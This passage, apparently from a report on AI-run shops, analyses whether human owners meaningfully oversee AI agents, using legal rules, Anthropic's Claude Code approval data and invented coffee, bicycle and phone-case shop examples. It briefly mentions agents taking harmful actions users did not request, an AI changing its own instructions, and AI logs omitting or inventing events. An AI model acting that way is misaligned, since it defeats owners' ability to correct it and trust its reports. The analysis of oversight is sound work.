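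The EU has been revising its digital rules since 2025 through the Digital Omnibus package, so anyone relying on Article 22 should check the text now in force. The UK has already replaced its version. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that Articles 22A to 22D took effect on 5 February 2026 and turned a general prohibition into a more permissive regime with safeguards. Under the UK text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". When such a decision is significant, a company must inform the people affected and let them make representations, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. Anyone judging the human's involvement must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make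 regulations about what counts as meaningful.

The parallel British rules for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), apply the same question to reconsidered decisions, so an official who reconsiders a case by running the same profile again may fail the test. An owner who checks the AI's proposal by asking the AI whether it is sure has much the same problem.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), began consulting on new guidance in March 2026. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making*, a law firm's summary of the draft, says the reviewer has to see the decision while it can still change, be able to alter it and have enough training. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment and concluded that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions", according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision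 making mean*. The employers often hadn't realised this, because they made the error of calling a process human-run when a human was merely involved somewhere in it.

These rules don't cover most of what a shop's AI decides, such as a change of bean supplier, because those decisions have no legal or similarly significant effect on a person. They might cover pricing. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* notes that the draft gives "dynamic pricing and discriminatory offers" as examples of decisions that may affect people's choices. Failing the legal test also doesn't make the AI responsible, because the company keeps the duties.

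### How often people look before they approve

The most detailed recent figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers. Until August 2026, it asked users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

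The experienced users also interrupted more, stopping Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work between a user's messages). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but not every interruption is supervision. About a third of those Anthropic sampled supplied missing context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more help.

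The same study looked at single actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of all actions, 87% of those for the simplest tasks and 67% of those for complex ones. These are upper limits because Claude, which Anthropic used to classify the actions, sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where a person can test the result before using it. E-commerce accounted for at most a few per cent, so the figures give little direct evidence about AI-run shops.

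People can approve a request without paying attention to it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of requests for permission to run a command, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for a whole task. They pushed back about thirteen times as often when asked what to do as when asked whether to take the next step.

A 97% approval rate could mean nearly all the commands were fine, so Anthropic ran an experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

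The testers caught the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The 5% rate matches the *E* of 0.05 in the coffee-shop example, so the example is less exaggerated than it might seem.

Psychologists call people's tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it, automation bias. The experiment's results are consistent with automation bias but don't establish it as the cause, because no comparison group reviewed the same requests from a human colleague. People may be just as careless with any long run of routine questions. The testers also had no money or code of their own at risk, so a real owner might do better. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random, so the decline could be due to fatigue, or the testers who got through many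 requests could have been hastier from the start.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish, because it was replacing human approval with an automatic checker. The checker blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic's counts imply that 110 commands, about a tenth, would have passed both the human and the checker. Despite these reservations, such a low human catch rate for *clearly* dangerous commands is strong evidence that an approval step can exist without anyone exercising judgement. Handing approvals to an automatic checker may well make an owner safer, but it leaves her deciding even less.

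Anthropic's data on real sessions are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic checker. However, a model graded the sessions, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

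### Signs of an empty approval

The time the owner takes to answer is the easiest sign to check, if the business logs when each request arrived and when she answered it. The AEPD describes a reviewer who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day, or about 21 pages a minute over eight hours. If the owner approves 31 purchases within a minute of opening the app, her review is no more credible. A long gap between request and answer proves less, because she may have been asleep for most of it.

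The share of proposals she changes is also informative when broken down by the size of the decision. The gap between 3% and 39% in Anthropic's data shows that one average can combine very different figures. An owner who approves every order but rewrites the monthly buying plan has authority over the plan, and the orders may just carry it out. If she never changes the plan either, her approvals of single orders are unlikely to make up for that.

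An investigator should then ask to see the screen she saw. The AEPD says a reviewer must be able to learn everything that shaped the automated decision, including relevant facts the system left out. If the screen shows only "New supplier, saves 18%, approve?", she has almost no basis for disagreeing, but she has some if it also shows the rejected suppliers and a link to the organic certificate. In the coffee-shop case, the investigator should check whether she could have learned from the screen that the beans weren't organic.

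Finally, refusing may cost her more than approving. The AEPD warns about reviewers whose organisation limits how many decisions they can dispute or penalises them for disputing any, and about people who hesitate to question a system because of what it cost. A sole owner has no employer to fear, but if each refusal means that she has to find a supplier herself by Friday, she will refuse very little. A hired nominal owner might lose her fee. It also matters what happens when she doesn't answer. If the order goes ahead after 24 hours of silence, or has already gone out when she gets the request, her approval is only a notification, whatever the app calls it. (Whether she could then stop the whole system is a separate matter.)

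### Good proposals or an absent reader

An owner accused of rubber-stamping can reasonably reply that she changes few proposals because the AI makes good ones. In the simplest version of the model, with only two serious options, *α* is the chance that the owner and the AI prefer the same one. She overrules a proposal only when she is informed and disagrees, so the share she changes is *E*(1 − *α*). The log can't settle whether she is right, because a low share can come from a small *E* or a large *α*.

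| | Careful owner | Absent owner |
|---|---|---|
| Choices she understands (*E*) | 100% | 5% |
| Chance that the AI's favourite is also hers (*α*) | 99% | 80% |
| Proposals she changes | 1% | 1% |
| Bad proposals she catches | 100% | 5% |

These two owners have identical approval records, but the careful one always gets the supplier she wants, while in 19% of cases the absent one approves something she would have rejected.

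To separate them, someone can plant a proposal that the owner would certainly refuse if she understood it. Her catch rate then depends only on *E*. Anthropic's experiment worked this way. For the coffee shop, the planted proposal might be an order for 400 kilos when the shop sells 40 a month, or a plan to buy from a supplier whose certificate expired last year.

For the result to mean anything, the planted item has to look like the AI's ordinary requests and arrive among them at an unpredictable time. The evidence of the error must be on the screen or one click away, since otherwise she could miss it because of the screen's design rather than a lack of care. The software must block the order even if she approves it. She should agree beforehand to unannounced testing during, say, the next three months. Her agreement will probably make her more careful for a while, so a poor result is more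 convincing than a good one.

A tester can learn little about one person from a single plant. Anthropic could use one plant per person because it wanted an average over a thousand people. An owner who misses ten out of ten very probably has a catch rate below about 26%, and twenty misses out of twenty lower that limit to about 14%. The tester should also compare the owner's catches with her refusals of ordinary proposals, because someone who rejects one proposal in seven at random will catch about one plant in seven without reading anything.

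Planting only obvious errors makes the estimate of *E* too high. An owner needs less knowledge to notice an order for ten times too much coffee than to recognise that a different supplier would have been better, and *E* refers to the second kind of knowledge. Planting a mixture of obvious and subtle errors gives a fairer estimate. An owner who catches only the obvious ones guards against disasters, but the AI still chooses among the reasonable options.

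A low share of changes can also be innocent if the AI has learned not to propose what the owner would refuse. Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone counting how often a boss overrules a subordinate must correct for this self-censorship, since subordinates stop proposing what they expect her to refuse. If the owner rejected a dozen uncertified suppliers in January and the AI saved a note about it, she may have nothing to reject in June, even though the AI is still following her judgement. Her influence shows up in the AI's saved notes and standing instructions, and in a refusal rate that started high and then fell, but not in a test with planted errors.

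An outsider such as a journalist or a lender usually can't plant mistakes, but the nearest substitute is a list of the business's real ones, with the approval record for each. If the owner approved the false organic label in four seconds, and the two other serious errors that year just as fast, that is fairly good evidence that she wasn't reading what she approved. The list leaves out any errors she stopped, so she should also have the chance to give examples of those, and she ought to remember a few if she has been checking.

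## Third check: whether the power to switch it off is real

An owner whose approvals decide nothing can still argue that she is the decision-maker. She may not read what she approves, but she has the password that stops the software. On this view, she permits every order the AI places by not stopping it.

### Control on standby

The philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of virtual control strengthens this reply. Someone has virtual control over a process if it normally runs acceptably without her and she *would* step in if it went wrong. *RSNSW Forum 2024 Philip Pettit keynote handout* (Pettit 2024) describes ways for citizens to control a government "on an active or standby basis". The coffee-shop owner could claim to be on standby. If she would stop the AI as soon as it cheated a customer, it seems odd to say that she has lost control just because she has never needed to stop it.

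Rules about who controls a company work similarly. The US Small Business Administration (SBA) has to check whether a firm that claims to be small is really under a bigger firm's control. Under its rule, eCFR's *How does SBA determine affiliation?*, the power to control counts even if nobody uses it. SmallGovCon's *SBA Affiliation Rules* describes an LLC whose operating agreement required 75% of the votes for any management action. One member held 48.54% and could block any of them, which counted as power to control whatever happened in practice. Under an accounting standard, IFRS's *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011), an investor who is able to direct a company's main activities likewise has power over it, even before using that ability.

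But neither rule treats every veto as control. The SBA does not count a minority shareholder's right to block extraordinary steps, such as dissolving or selling the company. The accounting standard does not count "protective" rights towards power, as AASB's *Appendix B*, the Australian text of its guidance, confirms. Protective rights can include a lender's rights that take effect only when a borrower breaks the loan terms.

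The coffee-shop owner would pass both tests because she can also rewrite the AI's instructions, replace it or do the buying herself. Her off switch adds little to those powers. If she had signed away everything except the right to close the shop, she would look more like the lender. These rules are for deciding whose accounts or headcount to combine, and an owner can control a company in that sense without having chosen anything it sells.

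### What a veto leaves open

A veto rules out some outcomes and leaves someone else to choose among the rest. Suppose the AI can buy from forty suppliers, and the owner would shut down the shop rather than deal with three of them. The AI picks one of the other thirty-seven, and her power to shut down the shop doesn't affect which one.

The AI's freedom also grows with the cost of stopping it. If a shutdown would cost the owner $2,500, it makes sense for her to tolerate any single decision she expects to cost less. A supply contract that wastes $900 will stay in place, even though she would never have signed it.

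A defender of virtual control might answer that the AI has learned what the owner would stop, just as it can learn which proposals she would refuse. If it hasn't learned this, it would choose the same supplier whether or not she could switch it off.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out to define "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners and governments were using about autonomous weapons. They argue that a human "in the loop" is not enough, since that person might push a button by reflex when a light goes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing.

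Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would have behaved differently if either had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and so would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

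The coffee shop's AI could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it buys whichever beans are cheapest. All spring the cheapest sellers happen to be certified, so the AI seems to follow the owner's wish to sell honest organic coffee. In June an uncertified seller undercuts them and gets the order. The owner's off switch worked the whole time, but the AI never based its buying on her reasons.

An investigator can test for tracking by asking the owner to change one instruction, for example to prefer small farms even if they cost 10% more, and checking whether the next month's orders change. An absentee owner can pass this test if she wrote good instructions before she left. It also matters whose reasons the AI tracks, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the reasons of designers or lawmakers as well as those of the person using the system. If the AI refuses to print a false label only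 because its developer trained it to, the label is under human control but not under the owner's control.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may justly hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where no one person meets both requirements, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. In the coffee shop, the developer might know that the AI can't recognise a forged certificate, while the owner, who expects to take the blame, believes that it checks every one.

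The person's understanding can come before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to make decisions when the crash happens, but responsibility traces back to the choice to drink. Similarly, an owner who was asleep when the AI bought the beans may be responsible because she handed over the purchasing without asking how it checks certificates. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also point out that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin. This reasoning supports holding an absentee owner responsible, but it is a poor argument that she decides, because the person who tosses a coin doesn't choose how it lands.

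Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that someone who delegates to an AI agent owes an explanation for harm within her role, even if she did everything right and could not have foreseen the harm, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. They distinguish this duty to answer from blame, which she can escape with a good justification or excuse.

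Both theories concern *moral* reasons, and few of a shop's decisions involve moral reasons. The choice between charging $14 and $15 for a bag of coffee, for example, is usually just commercial. An AI could therefore make nearly all the business decisions and still be under meaningful human control.

### What a working veto needs

Virtual control depends on the owner stepping in when something goes wrong. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things an overseer needs: the power to make a difference, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. For an owner with an off switch, these translate into five practical requirements.

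| What the owner must do | How she might fail | What an investigator can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Notice in time | She looks in on Sundays, and the AI pays suppliers on Tuesdays | Her login times and alert settings |
| Understand what she sees | The screen shows a higher profit but not the uncertified beans behind it | Her own account of a past problem |
| Have the technical means | Her password no longer works, or only the developer can reach the server | A timed test of the switch |
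| Be willing to use it | A halt would cost her more than the problem | An estimate of what a week's halt costs |
| Stop the AI before the harm is final | The payment has already cleared | A list of the actions she can still reverse |

Sterz and colleagues distinguish a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that doesn't work, from a real but unattractive option. A timed test can show whether the button works, but not whether the owner is paying attention. After a long run without trouble, people may develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

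These weaknesses compound, as an invented example shows. The AI agrees to pay $4,000 in advance to a supplier who will never deliver, and nobody can reverse the payment after noon on Friday. Suppose the owner has a 0.3 chance of noticing and understanding the problem in time. If she does, there is a 0.5 chance that she is willing to stop the AI, and if she tries, a 0.8 chance that the stop takes effect before the money is gone. Her chance of preventing the loss is therefore 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.12.

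In 100 cases like this, she would miss 70, notice 15 but let them go ahead, stop 3 too late and prevent 12. The 0.3 chance of noticing may be too high for someone who rarely looks, since Anthropic's testers caught less than 14% of the dangerous commands shown to them on screen.

A faster switch would help her least. Even if it always worked in time, her chance of preventing the loss would rise only from 12% to 15%. Alerts that raised her chance of noticing to 0.9 would increase her chance of preventing the loss to 36%, if she stayed as willing to act. But if frequent false alarms cut her willingness to 0.2, that chance would be about 14%, hardly better than without the alerts.

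When harm builds slowly, the coffee-shop owner has more chances to stop it, but there is less to notice each time. Baum and colleagues imagine an AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week most of them fall on students who need supervision, which the head would never have wanted. If the coffee-shop owner had four independent chances to catch a similar pattern, at 12% each, she would stop it about 40% of the time. But the chances probably aren't independent, because whatever kept her from seeing the pattern in the first week is likely to keep her from seeing it in the fourth.

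Baum and colleagues therefore want the human to do more beforehand. She writes a document stating what the AI is for, what it may not do, what it should take into account and when it must hand a matter back to her. She then reviews its work and revises the document. They admit that the paperwork can create an illusion of control. But if the AI actually follows her document, she influences choices that an off switch alone would leave to the AI.

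### Why owners hesitate

The $2,500 cost of a week's shutdown might consist of the $2,000 that the shop normally earns in a week after paying for beans and postage, plus $500 in discounts for customers whose prepaid orders arrive late. The storeroom lease and a part-time packer's wages cost $950 a week whether or not the shop is open, so they don't add to the cost of stopping, but the owner has to pay them out of her savings during the halt. In the case of the $4,000 payment, a halt is worth it to her only if she is more than 62.5% sure that the money would otherwise be lost.

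Some of her reasons to hesitate are good. Customers who have paid want their coffee, and the packer needs the work. Sterz and colleagues expect an overseer to weigh such interests, so an owner who lets a small mistake pass may be doing her job well. Her hesitation is more worrying when carrying on harms other people and stopping would cost her money. The false organic label, for example, cheats her customers but earns her money until somebody finds out.

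An owner who feels unable to stop the business may also feel less responsible for what it does. In an experiment on human oversight, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than participants who had a meaningful choice. Because the experiment measured feelings about a crash, it is only suggestive about shop owners.

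An owner is less likely to hesitate if she can switch off only part of what the AI does. If suspending purchasing costs her $200 and the AI can go on answering customers, she has good reason to do it over a $900 mistake. An investigator should therefore ask whether she can lower a spending limit or withdraw the AI's payment key without closing the shop.

### Stopping the software and ending the obligations

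Switching off the AI stops it from making decisions, but the company's commitments remain. The website may keep taking orders and the payment processor may keep charging subscribers, because both can run without the AI. Contracts the AI made for the company generally still bind the company, and the lease runs until it expires or somebody lawfully ends it. To close the business, the owner has to deliver or refund the outstanding orders, settle the debts, pay the packer, file the final tax return and dissolve the LLC.

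Dissolving the LLC doesn't switch off the AI. A program with a paid-up server and the key to a crypto wallet could keep placing orders in the name of a company that no longer exists. The owner may be able to dissolve the LLC while only the developer can reach the server, in which case she needs his help to stop the AI. Delaware's draft bill would require the ability to terminate the agent, but an owner also needs the money and records to deal with what the agent leaves behind.

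### What an unused switch proves

An owner may never have used the switch because nothing went wrong or because she never looked, so a year without a shutdown barely distinguishes a vigilant owner from an absentee. If there is a one-in-ten chance of a single serious problem in a year, a vigilant owner who would stop 90% of such problems has a 91% chance of getting through the year without using the switch. The absentee, who would stop 12%, has about a 99% chance.

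A year without a shutdown is much more informative if the investigator knows of problems that called for one. If there were three such problems, each an independent test, the vigilant owner would have left the business running through all three about 0.1% of the time, and the absentee owner about 68% of the time.

A successful timed test of the switch proves that the owner could have stopped the AI from making decisions, so it is fair to ask her why she let a known problem continue. Not using the switch doesn't prove that she chose what the AI did, agreed with it, or even knew about it. A single real shutdown that cost her money is better evidence, because it shows that she noticed something and was willing to act. But if the AI then chose the replacement supplier by itself, she decided only to drop the old one.

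## Measuring how much the human does

Testing an owner's approvals and off switch shows what she can change, but finding out how much she does change requires counting her interventions. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) defines a "human intervention rate" as how often a supervisor must step in, and counts manual approvals, corrections and rollbacks together. This is the obvious count, but it is misleading because it rates an owner who taps "yes" on 600 orders without reading them as far more involved than one who rewrites a dozen large orders.

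### Keeping an intervention log

A better measurement starts with an intervention log, a dated record of every time a human started, approved, changed, blocked or repaired something. Each entry gives the AI's proposal and what happened in the end. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the period before looking at any results, because a founder who chooses the dates afterwards can choose a quiet month.
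2. List the kinds of decision the business needs, such as what to sell, whom to buy from, what to charge and when to refund. Include the kinds that the AI never makes, since its own activity record will leave them out.
3. Log every intervention by every human, including people who aren't on the payroll.
4. Sort each one. The human may have initiated something the AI hadn't proposed, approved a proposal unchanged, corrected it, blocked it, or rescued the AI from a task it couldn't finish.
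5. Weight the interventions by the money involved, or by their consequences where money is a poor guide.
6. Ask what would have happened without each one.

The human's share of decisions depends on what counts as one decision. If an AI cuts 200 prices by 5% at once, that could count as one decision or 200, and counting 200 makes the human's share look tiny. It is fairer to count everything that follows from one judgement as one decision. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) did roughly this for about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, classified each as planning (what to do) or execution (how to do it), and attributed it to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. These figures are for programming, but the same split could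 easily appear in a shop whose owner chooses the products and leaves the listings to the AI.

Sorting also distinguishes using judgement from providing access. In its earlier study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that 35% of the times Claude stopped work were to offer the user a choice between approaches, while 12% were to request missing passwords or access. A person has to respond in both cases, but the log should record someone who only types in a password as a rescuer who made no choice.

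Weighting matters because most of what an AI agent does is easy to undo. The same study estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A plain count would bury those few actions among hundreds of trivial ones. Weighting actions by the money involved usually makes the important ones stand out, but it can miss some, such as printing "organic" on a label, which costs almost nothing.

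*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on AI for chemistry, excludes trivial actions differently, by dividing the number of mandatory human checkpoints by the number of consequential decisions. However, a checkpoint counts in full even if the human there never changes anything.

### One month in two shops

A hypothetical online shop that sells bicycle parts made 2,000 decisions in September and spent $40,000. The owner took part in 60 of the decisions, or 3%, so she could advertise the shop as 97% autonomous. She approved 40 proposals unchanged, such as the weekly order for inner tubes, and corrected 12, in one case by halving an order for racing saddles. She initiated five decisions, including one to add a new range of winter lights. She also rescued the shop three times, once when the payment processor froze its account and wanted to speak to a person.

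She reviewed 52 proposals in September and changed 12 of them, or 23%. That figure is rough because 52 is a small number. If September was typical, her long-run rate is probably between 14% and 36%.

The 60 decisions covered $28,000, or 70% of the month's spending, because the AI sent her the large orders and handled the small ones itself. That share overstates her influence, because $13,000 of it went on orders she approved exactly as the AI had proposed them. The decisions she initiated, corrected or rescued covered the other $15,000, or 37.5% of the month's spending. Even this figure may be too high, because it includes the full price of orders she may only have trimmed.

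Another invented shop sells phone cases, and it too made 2,000 decisions and spent $40,000. Both owners had given their AI little more than a product category and a budget. The phone-case shop's software requires the owner's approval for every payment. She approved 600 payments, or 30% of all decisions, with a median time of four seconds each, and didn't change or initiate any decisions.

The owner's median approval time doesn't show how long she spent on the slower approvals, which might have taken ten minutes each. Suppose the log shows that she approved the ten largest orders just as quickly. After 600 approvals without a change, her long-run rate of changes is probably below 0.5%. A test with planted errors would show whether she was inattentive or the AI's proposals were good.

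| | Bicycle-parts shop | Phone-case shop |
|---|---|---|
| Approved unchanged | 40 ($13,000) | 600 ($40,000) |
| Corrected | 12 ($9,000) | 0 |
| Initiated | 5 ($5,500) | 0 |
| Blocked | 0 | 0 |
| Rescued | 3 ($500) | 0 |
| Share of all decisions involving the owner | 3% | 30% |
| Share of spending involving the owner | 70% | 100% |
| Share of reviewed proposals she changed | 23% | 0% |
| Important decisions that would have gone differently without her | 12 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

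The last row depends on a list of each shop's important decisions. The investigator should draw up this list using a fixed rule, before seeing who made the decisions. Here, a decision counts as important if it committed more than $500, changed what the shop sells, or had irreversible effects.

The phone-case shop is more machine-directed than the bicycle shop, although its owner intervened ten times as often. All its purchases went ahead as the AI had planned them, while the bicycle shop's owner changed 12 of the 30 most important choices. Weighting the interventions by money doesn't correct the count here, because the phone-case shop's owner approved every dollar it spent.

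Some published scores would probably also rank the shops in the wrong order. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, bases an agent's autonomy score on how often it takes the initiative and how often it consults someone else. The phone-case shop's 600 requests would presumably count as consultations and lower its score. According to the framework, the score does not measure decision performance.

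### Without her, compared with what?

The bicycle shop's owner made 20 changes, 12 of which altered an important decision. Most of the other eight were small, such as rewording an advertisement. In one case, the AI had already scheduled the same order for the next day.

These judgements are most reliable for corrections, because the log contains the AI's original proposal. When the owner initiated something, an investigator can check whether it was already in the AI's plans. Rescues are harder to judge, and the best evidence is usually how the AI handled a similar failure without help.

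Comparing a business with and without its owner can mislead when payments need her approval. If the phone-case shop's owner disappeared, every payment would wait for her click and the shop would stop, so she would look indispensable. A better comparison is with a stand-in who approves everything and does nothing else. With the stand-in, September would have gone the same way at the phone-case shop but noticeably differently at the bicycle shop.

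Two formal measures of responsibility give the phone-case owner different scores for much the same reason. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes an older measure that gives a person a score of 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person's action. When an order needs only the owner's consent, *N* is 0 and she scores 1, because her refusal would have stopped it. If she had a partner who also approved the order, and one approval was enough, *N* would be 1 and she would score a half.

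Douer and Meyer's own measure asks how much of the outcome remains uncertain to someone who knows everything the machine did. In its simplest form, the human's share is

H(*Z* | *Y*) / H(*Z*),

where *Y* is the machine's recommendation, *Z* is what finally happens, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.

Suppose an AI recommends buying half the products it considers and skipping the rest. If the owner always follows its recommendations, as the phone-case owner does, H(*Z*) is one bit, but the recommendation leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, so her share is 0. If she instead reverses 23% of the buy recommendations and 23% of the skip recommendations, 0.78 bits of uncertainty remain and her share is 78%.

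That 78% is not the proportion of purchases she decided. An owner who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would score 100%, and one who always did the opposite of its recommendation would score 0. The measure also requires stable conditions and plenty of data. A small shop rarely has these, and Douer and Meyer advise caution without them. The measure is most useful near zero, where it gives a precise meaning to the idea of a human who has the last word but adds nothing. Douer and Meyer applied it to weapons whose operators can override the machine, and concluded that the human's share is often low even then.

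### What the log leaves out

The log starts when the business does, but the owner may have made her most important choices earlier. Suppose the phone-case owner had spent August choosing four designs, two suppliers and a minimum profit margin, and had told the AI to reorder any design when stock fell below 50. Almost every purchase in September would then follow from her rules, so it would be wrong to call the shop machine-directed, even though her approvals took only four seconds.

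An investigator should therefore list the choices made before launch, including the goal, the prompt, the tools, the budget and the permitted suppliers. The list should record when each choice was made, who made it, and how many important decisions it settled by leaving the AI only one acceptable option. A spending cap usually settles far fewer decisions than a rule to buy from one named supplier. Running Unattended gives its AI 60 days to reach $10,000 in revenue and forbids spam and fake reviews. According to the site, which the AI writes, the AI still chooses what to build, what to charge and where to find customers. If so, the human set the target and the limits but left most business decisions to the AI.

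People also change the rules between runs. A founder who restarts an AI every Monday with a better prompt can truthfully report four weeks without an intervention. One standing permission can also replace hundreds of approvals. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Such a rule lowers the count of interventions even though it is a bigger decision than any single approval.

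This makes falling counts hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people were granting Claude more autonomy. That is probably right, but better written instructions could also have contributed, and counting interventions per session doesn't measure those. In an AI-run shop, dated versions of the prompt and settings would show who changed what, including any changes the AI made to its own instructions.

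Logs rarely record unpaid help. The owner's brother might restart the server, or a packer might notice that a label is wrong. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* quotes an employee of an AI-managed store who has to "boss the boss" because the AI forgets things. Customers point out double charges, and a supplier's clerk may phone to ask whether the shop really wants 400 saddles. Such help means the AI deserves less credit for a smooth month, but it doesn't make the owner the decision-maker.

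Failed runs can disappear from the record. If a founder starts five AI-run shops, closes four and publicises the fifth, the fifth shop's log won't show the other four. Even if each shop had a 20% chance of making a profit through luck, there was a 67% chance that at least one would. The founder's choice of which shop to keep may also have mattered more than anything in that shop's log.

The human decides when to give up on a run, and that decision varies from person to person. Anthropic found that 19% of troubled coding sessions with apparent novices failed without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for more expert users. An AI can't always report such an ending because, as Running Unattended points out, a dead session can't report that it is dead. Bills from the AI provider may reveal earlier attempts, especially if they start months before the advertised launch.

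### Published scales of autonomy

Founders may offer a level on a published scale instead of a log. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Their five levels are named after the user's role:

1. An operator plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
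2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over any task.
3. A consultant gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads.
4. An approver deals only with what the agent can't settle alone, such as a missing password, a failure or a consequential action that needs consent.
5. An observer can read the activity log and use an emergency off switch, but has no other way to influence the agent.

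Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from ability, so their scale can place a capable agent at a low level. A test of ability would miss this distinction. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), for example, measures autonomy by the most complex task an agent can complete unaided at a success rate set in advance. An agent could score very well on that measure and still work for an owner who makes every choice herself.

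A design doesn't show how the human uses her role. The owners of both invented shops must approve large payments, so a founder could put both shops at level 4. In practice, the bicycle shop's owner gives direction like a consultant, while the phone-case shop's owner contributes no more than an observer would. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" at level 4, and they note that an agent needing one simple approval to earn revenue poses similar risks to an agent needing none.

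The scale also leaves out ownership. A "user" is whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI. If one AI manages a shop and asks a second AI to find suppliers, the two could work as level 2 collaborators with no human involved. A human user needn't be the owner either. A hired developer might operate the agent all day at level 1 for a nominal owner who has never seen it. The level doesn't show who keeps the profits, who is accountable to the bank or who could replace the agent.

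Few businesses would qualify for level 5 on a strict reading, since almost any owner can rewrite the instructions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) repeats a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That judgement is easier to accept if "fully autonomous" excludes agents whose owners could intervene but don't.

The names of autonomy levels can also mislead. *Defining AI Agents* compares the Feng scale with an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, which names its levels after the AI's role. On the Morris scale, a "consultant" is an AI that takes on a substantive role only when a human calls on it, while on the Feng scale the consultant is the human and the AI leads. A founder who advertises "consultant-level autonomy" could mean either.

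Older scales support grading the parts of a business separately. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the Feng levels to grade risk, traces the idea back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely controlling undersea machines. Parasuraman and colleagues later divided automated work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each with its own level of automation. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) likewise builds its five levels from four dimensions of authority. Because the bicycle shop's owner concentrates on buying, separate grades for pricing, buying and customer service would be more informative than one for the whole company.

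### Checking a log that the owner or the AI wrote

Owners have a reason to underreport their interventions if they market the business as autonomous, and to overreport them if they want to reassure a bank. Honest people also misjudge their own involvement. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey about model use. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. An AI's account may also omit events or include some that never happened.

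Bank statements are a good place to start because neither the owner nor the AI writes them. An investigator can match each payment to an AI decision or a log entry and ask about any that don't match. Missing payments matter too. If the shop advertised all month but its account shows no payment for adverts, the owner may have bought them with her own card.

If the AI works in scheduled sessions, message timestamps help show who sent a message. An email that a supplier received between sessions probably came from a person, unless somebody scheduled it earlier. Access records show who logged in to the shop's control panel and the server, and when. They prove little if the owner and the AI share a password, so each should have a separate account before measurement begins.

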